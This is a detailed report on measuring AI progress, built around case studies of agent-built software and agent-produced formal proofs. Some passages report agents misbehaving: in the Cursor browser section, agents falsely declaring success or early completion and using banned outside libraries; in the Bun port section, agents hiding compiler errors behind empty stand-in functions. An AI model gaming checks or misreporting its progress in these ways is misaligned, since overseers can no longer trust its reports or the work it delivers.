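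Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and the best predictor across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The METR measure is a logarithm, so a straight line there means exponential growth, and this result supports an exponential that steepened in 2024. But several continuously accelerating curves predicted about equally well on individual measures, and Epoch does not claim to know the exact growth rate. The two-line fits could have shown a slowdown if one had already begun, but none of the eight curves tested was an S-curve, and none could predict a future ceiling.

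Progress on WeirdML V2 did not speed up, and a single straight line fitted the results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this test and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change of pace. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

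### Capability has no natural unit

The same models follow an exponential curve on METR's chart but nearly a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 on the ECI and GPT-5 about 150, and the best released models have gained 14 to 16 points a year since 2024.

The difference comes almost entirely from the choice of axis, because the calculations behind the two charts are close relatives. Epoch's mathematics index, for example, models the chance of a correct answer as

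P(correct) = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

where σ is the logistic function, *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. METR's formula has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Epoch plots the ability itself. METR converts it back into hours, which turns a straight line into an exponential. At recent doubling times, a year's gain of about 15 ECI points corresponds to roughly three doublings of the horizon, or five points per doubling.

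Earthquakes have a similar pair of scales, magnitude and energy. One extra point of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a steady rise in magnitude is an exponential rise in energy. Physicists can measure the energy, so they know which scale shows a physical amount. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for AI capability.

Hours of human work are the most natural candidate for measuring capability, since they have a true zero and employers pay for labour by the hour. But the time a person needs may grow exponentially with difficulty, since a problem slightly beyond someone's training can take many times as long as one just within it. Steady gains in the difficulty that models can handle would then produce exponential gains in hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only three months after Claude Opus 4.5, yet it added more hours to the record than all earlier models since 2019 combined.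 If hours measured capability, that upgrade would account for more than half of all AI progress since 2019, and few users would describe it that way.

If new models stopped beating old ones, both METR's and Epoch's charts would go flat, whatever their scales. A sharp bend in 2024 would also normally appear on both, but it may come from the tests as well as from the models. If the tests that matter for the strongest models separate those models more sharply than older, easier tests separated earlier ones, scores can start to climb faster even though the models are improving at the same pace. ECI and METR's suite could share this distortion, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a speed-up than agreement between two independent measures would be.

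METR's scale has one uneven stretch. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It fitted a flexible curve, shared by all the models, instead of assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, the curve is almost flat, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Elsewhere it is close to a straight line. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. On all 12 of the paper's measures, the curve predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a straight line did.

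Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the record passed through the flat stretch, so some of the growth in those years required little extra ability. This does not explain the speed-up, because growth since then has been at least as fast on a part of the scale where each doubling is harder to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated the models' abilities directly, and after rescaling these almost matched METR's published trend. They do not dispute the exponential rise in hours, but they warn that longer tasks in future suites could introduce new flat or steep stretches that a straight-line fit would miss.

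### Office work and the rising tide

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech asked whether the pattern in METR's software tasks holds for other work. They had 41 language models attempt examples of 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of each job gave more than 60,000 ratings on a nine-point scale, where seven or above meant a manager could use the output without edits. The models reached that level 60% of the time.

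Task length had little effect. A tenfold longer task lowered the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to roughly 53%. On the curve that METR first fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, the same increase would lower success from 60% to about 31%. In roughly half of the job families, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of length from zero. Length may matter less here because text-based office tasks contain fewer steps that depend on one another, so an early mistake does less damage.

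The slope determines how progress feels to a worker. If success falls steeply with task length, a better model soon turns tasks just beyond the old limit from near-certain failures into near-certain successes, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. If the slope is shallow, a better model raises success a little on tasks of every length, like a rising tide. They found the second pattern, with newer models improving on short and long tasks by nearly the same amount. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to above 70%.

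These modest gains look much larger when expressed as a doubling time. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, slightly faster than METR's 89 days. In their data, doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a small improvement is enough to offset it. But the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. A short doubling time therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a particular job is about to become automatable.

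MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026), which announced an earlier version of the study, presents crashing waves as the exception across the economy. METR's results can still be right for software, since the two groups measured different work in different ways. Even in software, success on tasks of a fixed length would take roughly two to four years to rise from 10% to 90%, assuming a doubling time of 110 days and a slope between that of Claude Opus 4.6 and one twice as steep. At the pace and slope in the MIT data, the same rise would take about 12 years.

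But most of the MIT tasks start well above 10%. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues project success rates by 2030 of 88% to 97% at minimally sufficient quality, and 78% to 91% for work better than an average employee's. They regard this as a fast scenario, because growth in computing or improvements in algorithms could slow. The selection of tasks also favours language models, because they used GPT-4 to keep only tasks on which a model might cut the time needed by at least 10%, and excluded purely physical activities.

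## Large programs written by agents in one to two weeks

In the first half of 2026, developers let groups of agents work for one to two weeks on programs that would normally take a human team months or years. The coding company Cursor announced a web browser in January, and Anthropic announced a C compiler in February. In May, an Anthropic engineer used agents to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, into another programming language. Both companies sell coding agents, and each project is a single demonstration, so these projects don't show how often agents succeed at such work. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, tested agents on large programs under controlled conditions.

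### Cursor's browser

On 14 January, Wilson Lin of Cursor described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* how hundreds of agents had worked on a new browser for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. Lin had started with one agent running Claude Opus 4.5. He asked it for a detailed plan, then repeatedly told it to keep going. He later wrote in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agent lost track of its work and declared success when it was far from finished. After that attempt, he tried several ways of organising many agents.

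| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal agents sharing a task file, with locks | 20 agents did the work of one to three |
| The same without locks | Less waiting, but agents avoided hard tasks |
| A planner, an executor, workers and a judge | Better coordination, but the slowest worker held up the rest |
| One executor that planned and supervised everything | It stopped assigning work and claimed to have finished early |
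| Planners, subplanners and workers | The system ran for a week |

Agents were supposed to edit the task file only while holding a lock, a marker that only one agent can hold at a time. They held locks too long, never released them, or edited the file without one. Removing the locks reduced the waiting, but still no agent took responsibility for a large or difficult part of the browser.

In the final arrangement, a root planner breaks the user's instructions into tasks and writes no code. If part of the project is too big, it starts a subplanner, which takes over that part and can divide it again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and has no information about the larger system. When it finishes, it sends a report, including any concerns and unexpected findings, to the planner that set the task, which uses it to decide what to do next. At its peak, the system made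 about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. Lin reports that it needed no human intervention after it started.

Cursor published the code but at first gave no instructions for building it. Two days after the announcement, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that an attempt to compile the browser had stopped with 34 errors. Cursor's public build system also showed failures, and the blogger could not find a clean build among the last 100 commits. The blogger concluded that Cursor had created the impression of a working prototype without offering evidence.

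Cursor soon added build instructions, and the developer Simon Willison used them to compile and run the browser on a Mac. Willison wrote on Hacker News that the project could be built the whole time. He said the agents compiled it constantly and fixed errors as they arose, and that only the public build system was failing.

Lin's follow-up suggests how both accounts could be largely right. When his team required every commit to be free of errors, one typo could stop the whole system, so they let agents commit code with small errors for others to fix. Many commits would then fail to compile even if the agents often had a working browser. At 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits cover only six minutes of work. Still, outsiders could not build the version that Cursor first showed them, and Lin accepts that a system like this needs a separate, error-free copy of the code before release.

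The finished browser ran, but not well. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works". *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the Cursor engineer Jonas Nelle, who would not yet delete Chrome for it but thought it better than anything earlier models could have produced. Another participant in the Hacker News discussion had heard that it was very slow and failed to render most websites. Even so, Willison, who had predicted that a browser built largely by AI would appear in 2029, said he might have been off by three years.

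Accounts of FastRender's size differ. Lin's announcement gives over a million lines in 1,000 files, while Goldman describes agents coordinating across millions of lines. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) puts the total at over three million lines, or about 110 person-years of work. The counts may cover different dates or different sets of files. Size is a poor measure of achievement because duplicated or unnecessary code also raises the total. The same analysis gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees. Such code would be hard for people to fix and extend, and probably for agents too.

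Accounts also differ on the number of agents. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, refers to thousands of parallel agents, but Lin reports that most runs peaked at several hundred at once.

The claim that no human intervened applies only to the week-long run itself, which followed a good deal of human trial and error. Between runs, Lin's team rewrote the agents' instructions in response to problems. The first simple version of the browser had an architecture that could not be extended into a full browser, which Lin blames on the instructions. Agents also used some outside libraries although their task was to build the browser from scratch, and a later run began with a list of banned libraries.

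### Anthropic's C compiler

A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini set 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents to write one that could compile Linux. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust code at a cost of just under $20,000. They had no internet access, and the compiler uses no outside code except Rust's standard library.

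Carlini's harness was much simpler than Cursor's. It had no planner and ran each agent in a loop, starting a new session whenever the last one ended. An agent claimed a task by saving a small text file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same one, the version-control system Git forced the second to choose another. This worked for 16 equal agents, while Cursor's 20 had spent most of their time waiting. One likely reason is that Carlini's agents did not all have to edit one shared file. Their early work was also easy to divide, because a compiler test suite contains hundreds of separate tests and each agent could fix a different failure.

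Work on Linux was harder to divide, because all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new one. If the result failed to run, the fault had to involve the selected files, so each agent could search a different selection for a different bug. Most of Carlini's effort went into tests and feedback of this kind. Late in the project, he added stricter automatic checks because new features had begun to break old ones.

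The finished compiler can build a working Linux for three families of processor. It can also build the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis and the video software FFmpeg, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it still needs GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, because the code for that stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes and the new compiler's output was more than 60. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. The programs it builds are also less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off.

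Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but did not fully succeed. New features and fixes frequently broke working code, and he concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. A longer run with the same model would therefore probably have added little.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the language Swift, reviewed the code. He called it a "competent textbook implementation" (quoted in Willison, *The Claude C Compiler*) and compared it to the work of a strong undergraduate team. Textbooks and open-source projects cover C compilers thoroughly, so Claude had probably learned a lot about them in training, though it could not look anything up during the project.

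Carlini had used the same project to test earlier models in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Three months later, Opus 4.6 wrote one that could compile Linux. Because the goal stayed the same, this is better evidence of progress between models than a comparison of different projects. However, Carlini gives no success rates for the earlier models, and he credits rapid progress in harnesses as well as models.

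### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code to Rust between 3 and 14 May. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, and developers download its command-line tool more than 22 million times a month. Sumner created Bun and wrote its first version in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to decide when to release memory. Mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks, and the Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. Sumner joined Anthropic when it bought Bun in December 2025.

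He asked for a literal translation that kept the old architecture, and left improvements for later. The work took about 50 workflows, scripted loops in which some agents write code and others review it. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. A second document recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. The reviewers' only job was to find reasons the code would fail, and they did not see the writing agent's reasoning.

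None of the translated code worked at first. Once the agents had resolved circular dependencies between its parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the 64 agents. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, reducing the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May, the full suite passed on all six supported combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner made the Rust version the main one. On Linux alone, the suite has about 60,000 tests and makes nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

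Sumner supervised the run, spending most of the 11 days reading output and changing the workflows when something went wrong. Within minutes after the main translation began, agents were using Git commands that interfered with one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later, agents removed compiler errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

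At Anthropic's public prices, the port cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Rewrites also tend to overrun. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into two years or more, because the original program keeps gaining features that the new one must copy. A port that takes 11 days largely avoids this problem.

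Three engineer-years is about 6,000 hours, or roughly four hours for each of the 1,448 files, including testing. Four hours is well within the 12-hour horizon METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The files had circular dependencies, so they were not fully independent, but the port was still much closer to many medium-sized tasks than to one three-year task.

### How good the Rust version of Bun is

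By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, Zig runs the code inside an assertion, a check that some condition holds, in every version of a program, but the Rust assertion that replaced it runs only in debug versions. One of these assertions also updated the list of files that Bun reloads when a developer edits them, so reloading worked in debug versions but sometimes broke in release versions.

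Another mistake reduced the size of a block of memory from 2,048 entries to a placeholder of 64. This lowered the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached. Two reviewing agents and a very large test suite missed both mistakes.

Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, shows gains of 2% to 5% in most of the speed tests he gives, and uses 609 megabytes of memory instead of 6,745 after 2,000 builds of a test project in one process. Some of these gains came from work after the translation, and their size also depends on how good the old version was. Sumner notes that other Zig users did not have Bun's memory bugs. Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that when Sumner joined the Zig community, he rushed into problems he was not yet equipped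 to solve and got mediocre engineering results. If that was also true of parts of the old Bun, the program had plenty of room for improvement.

Anthropic has used the Rust version of Bun in Claude Code, its coding agent, since 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found a Bun version number that was not yet on general release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic is using the Rust version. Sumner also quotes an engineer at Prisma, a database company, who found that the Rust version handled memory and connection failures that had caused problems for Prisma before.

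A program in daily use is much stronger evidence than a browser that only partly works. But nearly all the public information about defects comes from Sumner, who works for the company that made the model. In early July, most users could still get the Rust version only as a test release. Less common uses of Bun may expose further mistakes.

### MirrorCode

In MirrorCode, agents write their own version of a program without access to its source code. They can run the original with any command and observe the output, and they get its documentation and some example tests. They have no internet access and have to work out a structure for the code themselves.

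The 25 target programs in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* include Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptographic tools. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of each program's tests, so an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers. The agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original, and only a score of 100% counts as a solution. Scoring runs on a separate system without the original program. Epoch AI also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded with the current setup.

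In *MirrorCode* (2026), METR's David Rein announced preliminary results on 10 April as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. In one of the best-known results, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, an evolutionary-tree toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The upper estimate is 8.5 times the lower one, or about three doublings. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, that is 11 months of progress, so the gotree result is too imprecise to place on METR's trend line. The best rebuilt versions also failed one of 2,001 tests, so strictly speaking agents did not solve the task.

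The full benchmark followed in June. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* reports solve rates of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the tested models reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, and failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. The 19-day run cost $2,600, while many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task.

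Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes results showing that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one run with a perfect score, and four more had a run above 99%. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

Clark also quotes the finding that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code, but The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest tasks. Epoch AI describes gotree as rebuilt even though it failed one test, and the same may be true of pkl. A program that fails one obscure test may still be useful to a researcher, but one faulty command in a security tool could be serious.

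The best model's solve rate of 56% is also lower than the share of programs rebuilt perfectly in at least one run, which was 68%. A company that publishes its best project is reporting something like the 68%, so a customer who starts one new project can expect a chance of success closer to 56%.

Two features of the benchmark may inflate the results. The targets are open-source programs, so the models had probably seen some of the original code in training. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did, but it does not rule out some effect. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argues that most of the targets are collections of standard functions with little overall architecture, so an agent can write them one small piece at a time. The successes are not trivial, because the programs are real software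 with hundreds to thousands of tests each, but this structure makes them weaker evidence about software whose parts depend closely on one another.

According to Epoch AI, leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Scores on the continuing leaderboard cannot be compared directly with these results, because the leaderboard drops the small programs and uses different budgets and programming languages. A lower score there for a newer model would not mean that agents had got worse.

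### From a half-working browser to a production port

The Bun port looks like a large advance on Cursor's browser. Sumner described it six months after Cursor's announcement but had completed it after only four.

| | Browser | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2026 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
| Model | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5, pre-release |
| Run length | About a week | Two weeks | 11 days |
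| Agents at once | Several hundred | 16 | About 64 at peak |
| Cost | Trillions of tokens | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Main human work | Instructions and harness | Tests and feedback | Guide and daily supervision |
| Existing material | Web standards | Test suites and GCC | Complete source code and tests |
| Result | Ran, with many faults | Built Linux with some help from GCC | In production by June |

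The browser and Bun results are compatible with either a big improvement in models or almost none, because the tasks were different. The agents that wrote the browser had to design a large program, while the agents that ported Bun started with a finished design and tests for nearly everything Bun was supposed to do. GPT-5.2 might have managed much of the Bun port in January, and Claude Fable 5 might have produced another half-working browser in May.

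The projects also used very different amounts of computing. Lin gives no cost in dollars, but at the Bun port's average price of about $2.10 per million tokens, the browser's two trillion tokens would cost around $4 million. The real figure could be well above or below that, since the models have different prices and much of Bun's total was cheap, repeated text. Still, the browser probably cost many times more than the port.

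Another of Cursor's January projects is more similar to the Bun port. Lin reports that agents moved Cursor's own code from Solid to React, two frameworks for building user interfaces. The project took over three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed Cursor's automatic tests but still needed careful review. The Bun port added about a million lines in 11 days, at least seven times as many per day, and was in production about a month later. The comparison suggests progress, though Sumner may have used more agents or supervised them more closely.

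Carlini's repeated compiler project and MirrorCode's rise from 30% to 56% are better evidence, because the tasks stayed largely the same while the models changed. Neither can establish steady compounding. MirrorCode's two scores, a year apart, fit a straight line, an exponential or a single jump. Compiling Linux is pass-or-fail, so a small gain in accuracy could turn a series of failures into a success.

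A fair comparison would give old and new models the same project, harness and budget, and run each model several times. Giving GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 five attempts each at the Bun port would cost about $1.65 million if every attempt cost as much as Sumner's. Human help would have to be the same for every attempt, or at least recorded by the hour, because one good idea, such as Carlini's use of GCC, can keep a run from stalling.

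Translation and new design would also need separate scores. To test new design, the organisers could write a specification and hidden tests for a program that doesn't yet exist, which would rule out memorised code. A few months later, they could ask other engineers or agents to add features, and measure how long this took and how much broke. A program with the browser's maintainability score might pass every test on the first day and still do badly when others tried to add features.

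## Two mathematical proofs produced in days

Bun's large test suite missed at least 19 faults in the Rust version. A formal proof is less likely to hide mistakes because a computer checks every step, so formal mathematics suits agents that work for days with little supervision. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents turned a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer code, producing the theorem's first complete formal proof in 11 days. In September, OpenAI claimed a new result, announcing that its agents had solved a Millennium Prize problem in less than four days. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven such problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each.

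### How agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* if *n* is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it, with help from Richard Taylor, and published the first complete proof in 1995.

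Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, which accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier results. A formal proof has to contain everything, including the obvious steps that proofs written for people skip and the results they cite from older papers. Much of what Wiles used to prove Fermat's Last Theorem was missing from Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a project to formalise the theorem, funded from 2024 to 2029. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, this phase of the project aims only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s.

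Claude's agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, which has four main steps:

1. Suppose a solution exists. Its numbers define an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, with unusual properties.
2. Work by Barry Mazur implies that a certain system of symmetries attached to this curve cannot split into simpler parts.
3. Wiles's method shows that the curve is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great many symmetries.
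4. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then implies that a much simpler modular form must exist, but there are no modular forms of that kind. The solution therefore cannot exist either.

The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng designed with his group at Columbia University.

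Prove2Me stores a project as a graph of theorem statements. Each statement links to the ones its proof relies on, and the links never form a circle, so no theorem can depend on itself. An agent can prove a theorem by assuming the statements it links to while other agents work on those. It can also see from the graph which statements still need proofs, even with no memory of earlier sessions. The platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up checking, and gives each statement a plain-language description so that agents can find and reuse it.

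Lean rejects faulty proofs, so errors could not build up from one theorem to the next as they did in the adding task that Sinha and colleagues gave to language models. But an agent could still waste days trying to prove a false statement, so other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample before any agent started to prove it.

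The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and about 30,000 by the eleventh. They often overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's part of the argument, but they finished it that evening. Another step, which they had expected to take weeks, took just over two hours, mostly because one agent had already proved the hard part in a different form.

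People wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Peng occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. The agents did build on earlier human work, including Mathlib and 106 files they adapted from Buzzard's project and another partial formalisation.

The final proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib. The run used about six billion output tokens from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. That averages about 200,000 tokens and 440 lines per theorem, so the run, like the Bun port, was largely a collection of medium-sized tasks. Unlike the agents that ported Bun, which started with a complete list of files, these agents had to work out most of the pieces themselves, and the pieces depended on one another in long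 chains.

### What the Fermat proof adds

Prove2Me checks each theorem separately, assuming that the statements it depends on are true. After the run, Anthropic's team therefore rebuilt the whole proof as a single Lean project and confirmed that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. One outside program then confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement, and another, an independent version of Lean's checker, accepted every step.

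Buzzard reviewed the proof and called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" in a comment that Anthropic published. He said that it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics, and that its many layers show AI formalisations are now sound enough to build on. He expects similar tools to find mistakes in published papers, reduce the work of referees and check mathematics written by language models.

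The proof adds no new mathematics, since experts had accepted Wiles's argument for decades. It also does little to make that argument easier to understand or reuse. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with Buzzard's project, and Claude listed several weaknesses:

- It proves the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases the argument needs.
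- The published files contain no comments, and nobody has refereed them as mathematics.
- About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another file.
- An update to Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs.

Buzzard's project is slower partly because people review every change, and its general results go into Mathlib for others to use. Claude's proof would not meet many of Mathlib's requirements for inclusion. The proof and Cursor's browser are both hard to maintain, but only the proof fully achieves what its makers set out to do.

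Anthropic's researchers also used the method on a smaller scale, formalising Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days with three personal Claude subscriptions. This suggests the method doesn't need a company's computing budget. But Anthropic chose which runs to report, and its first attempts at Fermat failed.

### The Navier–Stokes problem and the external force

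The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid of constant density, the main one is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* is its pressure (divided by the density), *ν* is its viscosity and *f* is any external force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit within a finite time. Real fluids cannot move infinitely fast, so a singularity would mark a point where the equations stop describing them.

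The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them is enough.

| Version | Claim | Setting | External force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flows always stay smooth | Unlimited space | None |
| B | Flows always stay smooth | Space that repeats periodically | None |
| C | Some flow breaks down | Unlimited space | Allowed if smooth |
| D | Some flow breaks down | Space that repeats periodically | Allowed if smooth |

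OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D, which say that a fluid can develop a singularity when an external force acts on it. The result would settle the official problem but leave open whether a singularity can develop without an external force, the case covered by statements A and B.

The problem is still hard when a force is allowed. For any motion, one can rearrange the equation to find the force that would produce it. But if the speed becomes infinite, the force usually does too, which the problem does not allow. The difficulty is finding a motion for which the growing terms in the equation cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin thread. Its core spins ever faster as it shrinks, but the total energy stays finite.

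Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, had developed the general approach over several years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a flow with a singularity. By 2023, this had worked for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The remaining obstacle was that the combined force was not smooth, even though the force for each layer was. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

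### What people and agents did in the 88-hour run

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all six that were still open, along with some easier questions. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

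The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. OpenAI does not report that people contributed any mathematics, but its staff steered the work in several ways:

- They asked some groups to prove versions A and B and others to prove C and D.
- After nearly 100 agents had found a singularity in the Euler equations without an external force, in about 50 hours, they decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler result.
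- They replaced the model with a further trained version during the run.
- They encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's Codex to collect the best ideas from each and pass them on.

The group that found the proof had received ideas in this way. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, more than 20 times as many as the Fermat run. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost at "millions of dollars".

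The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, but the effort started with far fewer. Counting 10,000 agents for all 88 hours gives 440 working years, which probably overstates the agent-hours. Such figures are rough, since the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used a different conversion and got about 4,000 years of one person's thinking.

The number of agents may also have mattered less than the headlines suggested. Patel published *Noam Brown* (2026), an interview with Brown, nine days after the announcement. 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese-language summary of the interview, reports that Brown mainly credited a strong general model and thought the multi-agent set-up contributed at most 10%. Brown has worked on multi-agent reasoning for years, so he had little reason to play down the set-up's role, though OpenAI benefits when people credit its model.

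The 10% is hard to interpret because OpenAI has reported no run with a single agent or a small group. A set-up that adds 10% could still make the difference between a proof and a near miss. It could also explain the run's speed, since one agent working at the speed of each agent in the group would need decades to produce 130 billion tokens. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* argues that large groups are a new way to turn more computing into better results, at least up to a point. OpenAI has started to train models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages, so some of the skill at working together may now be part of the model itself, which would make Brown's division between the model and the set-up less clear.

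### The dispute over credit

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced several closely related results from his work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had worked together for nearly a year, outside Alpöge's job, using Claude and Codex. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until 15 August, when they extended the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa to prove that the Euler equations can develop a singularity. Their proof used a smooth external force, which overcame the obstacle for Euler that still remained for Navier–Stokes.

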